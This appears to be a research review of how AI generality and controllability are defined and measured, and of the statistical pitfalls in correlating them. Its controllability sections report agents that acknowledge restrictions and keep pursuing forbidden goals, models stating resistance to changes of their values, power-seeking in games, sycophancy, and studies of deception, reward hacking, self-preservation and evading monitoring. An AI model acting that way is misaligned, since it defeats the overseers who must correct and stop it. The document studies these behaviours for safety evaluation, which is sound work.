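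The paper also gives two definitions of generality. Dhar and colleagues first define it as average performance, which would rise with any improvement in ability. They then argue, correctly, that two systems with the same average can fail in very different places, and switch to the inverse of a spread. They present their spread as following the 2021 paper, but it is a different formula:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

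Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system passes. This formula gives A a generality of 0.31 and B 1.22, so the weaker system looks four times as general only because its successes cover a shorter range. Upside-down gets the same 0.31 as A. The argument for looking beyond the average still holds, but a tester should use the 2021 formula.

### Difficulty levels for language models

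To draw a difficulty curve for a language model, a tester needs to know how hard each question is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides difficulty levels in ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Every question has a level on each of 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

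Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover other reasons a question might be hard. A typical question may be easy because the model saw something similar in training. Ten simple additions in one question are harder than one because there are more chances to make a mistake, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

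A language model assigned the levels from written instructions, and Zhou and colleagues checked how well its levels agreed with people's. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The tester plots a model's success against the demand level on each scale and turns the 18 curves into 18 ability scores. Because abilities and demands are on the same scales, the tester can compare them directly. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2.

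Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and understanding other people. The levels also helped predict whether a model would get a particular question right. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on the question's text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This suggests that the scales capture much of what makes a question hard, at least for models of o1's generation.

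Many of the benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test, or also required other abilities. Someone who counts the benchmarks a model passes may therefore count the same ability several times.

ADeLe's levels come from the content of the questions, so a weakness that all models share stays visible. But the levels don't provide the single difficulty axis that $\Gamma$ requires. A tester could use each question's highest demand as its difficulty, or calculate a separate generality for each scale, and the results might differ.

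### Jaggedness relative to people

Morris and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on jagged profiles, use people's results to put different tasks on a common scale. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. They cap the result at $C$ in either direction, with $C = 3$ as an example, so that one extraordinary skill can't dominate. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these capped scores over $N$ tasks:

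$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right) \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a $J$ of 0. The index therefore keeps unevenness apart from the average, $\bar{z}'$. Their worked example uses a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | $J$ |
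|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is stronger than its predecessor, and also smoother because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues give the figures only to illustrate the method.

The example also mixes human baselines, scoring mathematics relative to experts and puzzles relative to a more ordinary group. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their $J$ values would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. The cap will also become a problem as models improve, because a model that reached it on every task would have a $J$ of 0, however uneven its abilities were above that level. Part of any future fall in measured jaggedness could therefore reflect greater capability rather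 than more even abilities.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Measuring breadth separately is useful only if language models differ in more than overall strength. On ordinary benchmarks, most of the differences seem to lie along one dimension. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

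Zhu then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. It captured 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is usually 40–60%.

Other studies also found that one dimension dominates, but the share of variation it explained differed. The share was 90% in Krakauer's study of 19 models on five benchmarks, and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models on ten. It was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a dataset that included video and computer-use tests and filled in missing scores with estimates. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the earliest such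 study found three factors, the largest of which explained 33% of the shared variation.

Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on the fall included zero.

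Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, and suggests that models may be specialising. But the 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks. With so little data, the first component would explain roughly 60% by chance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

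The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this common dimension into a score. At the time of the Claudiness analysis, it combined 39 benchmarks. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, so that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is, in essence,

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from published results, so models can have comparable scores without taking the same tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

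In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark correlations, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.90 between a benchmark and the ECI. The second figure is high partly because each benchmark helps determine the index. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* also reports that widely spaced release dates inflate some of the correlations between benchmarks.

The ECI is a reasonable measure of overall strength, but not of breadth. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. A low ECI can therefore mean either a weak generalist or a strong specialist.

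### What remains for a measure of breadth

Among current language models, a measure of breadth adds fairly little to what overall ability already explains about scores on ordinary benchmarks. Zhu withheld each of four economic benchmarks in turn, including GDPval, and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the three factors did worse than the average.

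Two models with the same ECI can still be good at different things. Epoch AI found a weaker second component, on which models score high if they are good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern with separate indices for the two fields, though the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI.

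Factor analysis also misses weaknesses that all models share, just as it misses abilities that all healthy adults share. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and those identical scores would contribute nothing to the analysis. Comparing the models with people, or with difficulty levels set in advance, would reveal this weakness.

The choice of systems also matters, because these studies cover language models that companies built for a wide range of tasks, and a chess engine or a self-driving car can't take most of the tests. Epoch's article considers two explanations for the common factor. Either one underlying ability improves performance on many tasks, or developers work separately on each skill because customers want them all. The author thinks Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the common factor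 could weaken once companies have reasons to specialise.

A study of generality and controllability that tested only chatbots would have little chance of separating breadth from overall ability. It would need to include some strong specialists and weak generalists, and to score each system's overall ability so that it could adjust the correlation between generality and controllability for it.

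## How controllability is measured and what it has been correlated with

A study of generality and controllability also needs a controllability score, and controllability, like generality, has several meanings. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on loss of control for never defining the control that people would lose. Under their definition, a person is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could therefore lose control over their country's food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no system disobeyed an order.

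A narrower definition is more practical for scoring a single system. Li, Feng and Sun's *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* calls a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when nobody intervenes. A tester still has to decide whose orders count, because the customer using an office assistant, the company running it and the developer of the underlying model may give conflicting orders.

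Tests also differ in how much interpretation they expect from the system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, borrow four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

| Kind of control | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Follows direct orders literally |
| Implicit | Interprets orders with common sense |
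| Intention-based | Works out what people want and does that |
| Delegated | Acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders |

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They exclude explicit control because literal obedience can be unsafe. A test of stop commands measures literal obedience, so a system could pass it and still be out of control by their definition.

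Existing tests measure at least three things: whether a system follows instructions and limits, whether it accepts correction or shutdown, and how likely people are to lose control of it altogether. A system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Following instructions and limits

Li, Feng and Sun built ControlBench to test whether AI agents respect limits. It has 900 high-risk tasks in six categories, such as gathering information about an organisation's internal systems. Each task gives the agent a goal, a control condition such as a restriction or a stop signal, and something it must not do. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent carries on despite these limits, so a lower score is better.

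An agent running on GPT-5.2 carried on in 63% of the tasks. Adding publicly available safety instructions reduced this to 58%, and a system that chose instructions automatically reduced it to 59%. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test can't show which safeguard works better.

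Li, Feng and Sun generated the tasks with adversarial prompting and kept only those with a real conflict between the goal and the limit, so the 63% doesn't describe ordinary use. An agent that fails one of these tasks is often obeying someone with less authority than the person or rule it violates. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent stays useful, which is part of their definition, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect 0%. The main results cover one model in three configurations, which is too few to correlate the score with anything.

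### Accepting correction or shutdown

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. The corrigibility score in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is about changes to a model's values and is based on the model's stated preferences.

The researchers showed each model pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which it preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the answers to estimate a utility $U$ for every outcome, which is higher the more the model prefers it. They then added outcomes in which the model's own preference would be reversed in the future, so that a model that now cares more about poverty would come to care more about the kayak. The corrigibility score is a correlation within one model, taken over many pairs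 of outcomes $o_1$ and $o_2$:

$$c = \mathrm{corr}\Big(\,|U(o_1)-U(o_2)|,\ \ U(\text{preference between } o_1 \text{ and } o_2 \text{ reversed})\Big)$$

A negative score means that the stronger a model's preference is, the less the model favors reversing it. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as unwillingness to have deeply held values changed.

The score doesn't record how much a model dislikes change overall. Here are two invented models:

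| Strength of the preference reversed | Model A's utility for the reversal | Model B's utility for the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Corrigibility score** | **0.06** | **−1.00** |

Judged by the correlation alone, model A looks far more corrigible than model B, even though A assigns negative utility to every reversal of its values and B assigns positive utility to all of them. Researchers who want to know whether a model accepts correction should therefore also look at the average utility of the reversals.

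Mazeika and colleagues collected preferences from 23 language models, ranging from the very small open model Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. They found a correlation of −0.64 between the models' corrigibility scores and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, meaning that more capable models tended to be less willing to have their values changed. If the comparison included all 23 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.83 to −0.31, so the correlation is fairly certain to be negative for models of that period, but its strength is uncertain.

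Part of the trend may come from noise. A model that answered at random would have a corrigibility score near zero, because its estimated utilities would be meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues also found that preferences become more consistent as MMLU accuracy rises, with a correlation of 0.76. So the weakest models may score near zero because their answers are erratic, while the strongest may score below zero because their answers are consistent enough to show a pattern. Comparing only models with equally consistent preferences would help show how much of the trend comes from noise.

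A low score is also not always a bad sign. A model that strongly prefers a world without an asteroid impact should dislike a future in which it wants an impact. The worry is that it would also dislike changes to values that its developers have good reason to correct.

Mazeika and colleagues state that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. A model might state a preference against a change and still accept it, or the reverse. There is some evidence that stated preferences predict other answers. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These answers don't establish whether a model would comply with a shutdown command. Testing that would require giving a working agent the command and observing its response.

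### The risk of losing control altogether

People can usually recover from a single act of disobedience by an AI system. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale by Stix and others that grades loss of control by how much harm results and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be stopped, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to stop. Nobody can measure strict loss of control directly, because by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to prevent.

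*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of losing control from tests of three factors: motives that diverge from what people intend, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It multiplies the three, on the reasoning that control is at serious risk only when all of them occur together.

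The study scored 13 models: five from the Qwen family, five other open models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulations of loss of control. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it assumes the models are independent of one another, which the five Qwen models probably aren't.

The 0.84 means that short tests of the components predict the outcome of longer simulations. It doesn't measure a link between capability and loss of control. Huang and colleagues report that capability alone doesn't explain how the models rank, which makes their score more informative than a capability benchmark, although capability is one of its three factors.

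Both the score and the failures come from artificial settings, and the wider evidence on loss of control has the same weakness. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

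| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Gaming the measure of success | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or change | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's beliefs or actions | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in new settings | Weakly plausible |
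| Agency | Autonomy, complex goals and generality | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without human help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the risk is. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while the two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly achieve it for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test might itself cause harm.

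The review's table may overstate the evidence, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. But the systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show the properties more clearly. The verdict on situational awareness in particular may be out of date, which matters for correlations between capability and test results. If stronger models are better at recognising a test, their behaviour in it is a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere, and such a correlation could be badly wrong.

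### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in a controllability test. An agent might cross a limit because it didn't understand it, or because it understood and carried on anyway. Greater capability would probably fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure capability and propensity separately. The chance of success rises steadily with capability, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless gambles on the $500.

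If $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity and the task requires it to lie between $b_l$ and $b_u$, the probability of success is

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how steeply it rises, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. One curve penalises too little of the propensity and the other too much. Without an upper limit, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve.

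Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities: preferring red or blue, seeking or avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Measurements on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone.

The idea of an ideal band fits controllability well, though controllability isn't one of the four propensities. An agent that never yields is outside its owner's control, and so is one that yields to any text claiming authority, because a stranger could take it over through a web page. A test that only counts how often an agent yields would give the second kind a perfect score.

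### Correlations with capability

In 2024, researchers began checking systematically whether safety scores merely track capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried in *Safetywashing* that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on the common factor in 12 benchmarks. That factor captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, to measure how closely each safety benchmark tracked the capability score.

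The rows with 26 models in the table are some of their results, and the other two rows are from *Utility Engineering*. In every row, a higher safety score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave less safely.

| Safety score | Models | Capability measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 26 | Common factor | 0.82 |
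| Giving answers people prefer in conversation (MT-Bench) | 26 | Common factor | 0.79 |
| Avoiding power in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | 26 | Common factor | −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | 26 | Common factor | −0.67 |
| Accepting changes to its own values | Up to 23 | MMLU | −0.64 |
| Not valuing power that relies on force | Up to 23 | MMLU | 0.64 |

ETHICS and MT-Bench mainly test what a model can do. Recognising a moral problem takes knowledge, and people prefer answers from a more competent assistant. Their correlations with capability are higher than the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks (0.68), so they add little to a capability score. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on both.

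Ren and colleagues classify the two negative results as low correlations, because they were looking for benchmarks that improve automatically as models get stronger. For a study of controllability, −0.67 is as strong a relationship as 0.67. They also found nearly the same figure for sycophancy, −0.66, in base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

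The MACHIAVELLI result is harder to interpret because a model that can't follow a game's plot will struggle to gain power in it, however much it tends to seek power. Some of the −0.46 may therefore reflect skill at the game. A researcher could check this by comparing models that play equally well.

*Utility Engineering*, which shares several authors with the 2024 study, moved from benchmark scores to the preferences behind a model's answers. Its two rows show almost exactly opposite correlations with MMLU accuracy: negative if controllability means accepting changes to one's values, and positive if it means not wanting to coerce anyone. Both correlations come from the same research project and use the same capability measure, so changing the definition of controllability is enough to reverse the sign.

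More capable models expressed less liking for coercive power in one study, but gained more power in the games in another. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and power in the games didn't have to involve force. They do suggest that a model's stated dislike of coercion is weak evidence of how it will act when it can gain power in other ways.

### No correlation yet with generality

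None of these studies correlates controllability with a measure of generality. MMLU accuracy and the common factor in benchmark scores both measure overall strength. Uuk and colleagues list generality as one of three parts of agency, so a rating of agency doesn't isolate generality.

Combining published scores would not fill the gap. None of the 13 models with a loss-of-control score appears among the seven in the ARC-AGI-3 results table, and none has an AGI score over the ten human abilities. Only three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have automation rates on the Remote Labor Index. Those rates come from different rounds of testing and differ by at most three projects.

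## How the definition of generality changes the correlation

An invented example shows how much the correlation between generality and controllability could depend on the definition of generality. Suppose a researcher tests four systems in five domains and records each system's percentile relative to people in each domain. A system's controllability score is the percentage of the time it obeys commands to stop, change course or respect a limit.

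| System | Programming | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Memory | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0.90 |
| X | 99 | 99 | 95 | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Y | 80 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 0.85 |
| Z | 95 | 95 | 92 | 60 | 30 | 0.75 |

The researcher could turn the percentiles into a generality score in at least four ways. The next table shows each score's rank correlation with controllability, first for these four systems and then with a fifth added. The fifth is a specialist programming tool at the 99th percentile in programming and the 5th in everything else, with a controllability of 0.98. Tied systems each get the average of their ranks.

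| Generality score | W | X | Y | Z | Correlation, four systems | Specialist | Correlation, five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains at 50 or above | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | +0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Domains at 90 or above | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.89 | 1 | −0.63 |
| Lowest domain | 55 | 10 | 70 | 30 | +0.80 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Mean | 55 | 68.6 | 76 | 74.4 | −0.20 | 23.8 | −0.60 |

With a threshold of 50, W and Y pass all five domains and are also the two most controllable systems, while X passes the fewest and is the least controllable. The correlation is just below 1 because W and Y pass the same number of domains but differ in controllability. With a threshold of 90, W and Y pass no domains, and X and Z pass three each. The two least controllable systems are then the two most general, so the correlation is strongly negative.

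Scoring by the lowest domain gives nearly the same order as the first count, because X and Z have both the worst gaps and the worst controllability. Y now ranks above W, although W is more controllable, which lowers the correlation to 0.80. The mean correlates negatively with controllability only because W has the lowest mean and the highest controllability. Without W, the correlation is perfect and positive.

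Adding the specialist lowers three of the four correlations, because it is the most controllable system and ranks last on the first count, the lowest domain and the mean. On the mean, W also has a low score and high controllability, so adding the specialist makes the correlation fall from −0.20 to −0.60. On the count at 90, the specialist ranks in the middle, which weakens the negative trend. A researcher who wants to know whether general systems are harder to control than narrow ones needs to include the specialist, but one comparing general assistants with each other would leave it out.

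None of these correlations would be good evidence about real systems. If four systems were ranked at random on both scores, the correlation would still be 0.80 or higher one time in six.

The researcher can't compute learning efficiency from the table, because it has only the final scores and not the prior knowledge or experience that produced them. W might have reached the 55th percentile after a thousand examples or a trillion. The researcher also can't compute the difficulty-based measure of generality, because the table doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

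Real scores can change order in the same way. Fourati lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro comes first on both the mean and the number of benchmarks with a score of at least 50. The other three models come in a different order on each:

| Model | Mean score | Benchmarks at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 10 |
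| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 12 |

The two generality scores have a rank correlation of only 0.40 with each other, so they could easily have different correlations with controllability.

### What a result would mean under each definition

A researcher who chose universal intelligence would first have to produce AIQ scores for language models. A negative correlation would mean that agents are harder to control when they collect more reward across many environments. That would fit the worry that a strong reward-seeker resists interruptions. A positive correlation might mean that such agents are better at learning what their operators want.

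Either result would hold only for the chosen reference machine. The controllability test would also have to avoid rewarding the agent for obeying. Otherwise it would be one more environment with rewards, and the best reward-seekers would obey to get the reward.

For skill-acquisition efficiency, a negative correlation could mean that systems quick to work out unfamiliar rules are also quick to find ways around restrictions. A positive one could mean that they need fewer corrections to learn what people want. The available proxy is ARC-AGI-3, whose scores cluster near zero or the maximum. Among the seven models with a score from the minimal harness, GPT-6 Astra alone accounts for 68% of the variation, measured by squared distance from the mean. An ordinary correlation would therefore mostly reflect how controllable Astra is. A rank correlation would reduce Astra's influence, but it would give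 the gap between 0.1% and 0.2% the same weight as the gap between 30% and 63%.

In the Levels of AGI matrix, the meaning of "most tasks" can reverse the sign of the correlation between level and controllability. If it means more than half of the five domains, W and Y are Competent, X and Z are Expert, and the correlation is −0.89. If it means at least 90%, a system has to reach the level in all five domains. W and Y are still Competent, but X and Z drop to Emerging, and the correlation becomes +0.89.

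A negative correlation with level would also be hard to attribute to breadth, because a system can rise a level by getting better at the same tasks. Systems in the same cell would show no variation. The matrix might be more useful for comparing the average controllability of narrow and general systems.

When a score is built from human abilities, the correlation depends on how the domains are weighted and averaged. The mean of the five domains gives a correlation of −0.20 with equal weights, −0.80 if programming makes up half of the score and the other domains share the rest, and +0.40 if memory makes up half. A geometric mean with equal weights also gives +0.40. A negative correlation would mean that systems closer to the full range of human abilities are harder to control. But if it appeared only when programming had a heavy weight, the better conclusion would be that systems that are good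 at programming are harder to control, which is narrower and probably more useful.

Task coverage is the closest of these scores to the ordinary meaning of generality. A negative correlation at a modest threshold would mean that systems able to do more kinds of work adequately tend to be harder to control, which would support the case for specialised AI. If the correlation appeared only at a high threshold, expertise would be a more likely explanation than breadth.

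A small change in the threshold can change the result. In the example, the correlation is +0.95 at the 50th percentile, −0.20 at the 60th and −0.95 at the 80th. The choice of tasks matters as much, which Majumdar argues is true for any verdict on generality. If the researcher dropped vision and memory, all four systems would pass the remaining three domains at the 50th percentile. They would then have the same generality score, so no correlation could be calculated. The researcher could plot the correlation at every threshold, as Reed and colleagues did for Gato's task count.

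### Small samples

Even with an agreed definition, a study of a dozen or so models could say little about the size of a correlation. Huang and colleagues' study of loss of control had 13 models. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.82. The usual way to calculate this is to convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical, and then convert the ends of the interval back:

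$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{interval for } z = z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.55 and the margin is 0.62, so the interval includes zero. With 103 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.34 to 0.63.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation that disappeared in a larger sample. The paper tests whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents rank models in the same order. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

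Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those best at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The rank correlation was −0.64. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Small samples are especially risky when the researcher can choose among several generality scores after seeing the data. With four scores and seven models, at least one strong correlation could easily turn up by chance. Naming the main score before testing begins would prevent the researcher from choosing it for its correlation, and the researcher could still publish the other scores.

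### Noisy scores

A score's reliability is the share of its variation between systems that reflects real differences instead of noise. Noise in either score usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If $R_G$ and $R_C$ are the reliabilities of the generality and controllability scores, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_G R_C}$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as about 0.39. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.39 runs from about −0.21 to 0.77, so a study could easily miss a fairly strong relationship.

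A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a controllability test. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, and estimated a reliability of 0.70 from how well the two sets of results matched. Some noise is also unavoidable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that models' scores on two separate runs can't correlate perfectly if a task has several valid answers and the grader accepts only one, chosen at random.

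A researcher who knows the reliabilities can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root, which turns 0.39 back into 0.6. But the division also widens the interval, to between about −0.32 and 1.19. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the corrected interval mainly shows that 13 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

### Narrow ranges

Testing only similar systems also weakens a correlation. Suppose generality and controllability have a straight-line correlation $r$ across all AI systems, and the systems in a study have only a fraction $u$ of the full spread in generality. The study would find

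$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread of generality scores in a sample reduces a correlation of 0.6 to 0.35. A study of the ten best chatbots might therefore find almost no correlation between generality and difficulty of control, even if chatbots are much harder to control than spam filters.

An easy test can narrow the range of controllability scores as well. Wang and colleagues gave 22 models harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With one well-known jailbreak, 11 of the models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation with AgentHarm, adjusted for capability, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

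*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by dropping the four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored the median one. It had started with the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

A correlation near zero is ambiguous. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings from users' votes, and concluded that capability is largely decoupled from safety. That may be right, but noise or a narrow range of scores could also produce a correlation this low. Ren and colleagues point out that a safety benchmark's low correlation with capability doesn't show that the benchmark is a good one.

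Release decisions may narrow the range further. If companies withhold their least controllable models, outside researchers can test only those that passed an internal check, and a real relationship may look weaker than it is.

### Related models

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from one family share training data, methods and sometimes an ancestor, so they tend to have similar scores. Suppose a study has 12 models in four families of three, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at 0.8 on both generality and controllability. As a rough guide, the effective number of models is

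$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_G\,\rho_C} = \frac{12}{1+2\times 0.8\times 0.8} \approx 5$$

where $m$ is the size of each family and $\rho_G$ and $\rho_C$ are the correlations within a family. With five independent models, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval of −0.68 to 0.96.

A better approach is to resample whole families or developers. The researcher repeatedly draws a random set of developers, includes all their models, and recalculates the correlation. Wang and colleagues did this for their correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test across 19 models from eight developers. The interval was 0.17 to 0.97, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.9 if the models were treated as independent. With one developer left out at a time, their near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

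Testing the same model many times creates a similar problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the model. The correlation was −0.03 after subtracting each model's average and each language's average. The original figure therefore came almost entirely from overall differences among only ten models and among only ten languages. A study that ran ten systems in ten harnesses would have the same weakness if it counted the combinations as 100 separate systems.

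### Shared ingredients

Two scores can correlate because they partly measure the same thing. Suppose breadth, autonomy and obedience are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a researcher defines generality as breadth plus autonomy, and controllability as obedience minus autonomy, the two scores have a correlation of −0.5 because autonomy raises one and lowers the other. OpenAI's definition of AGI has the same overlap because it includes autonomy. Majumdar's includes respect for constraints, which would push the correlation upwards.

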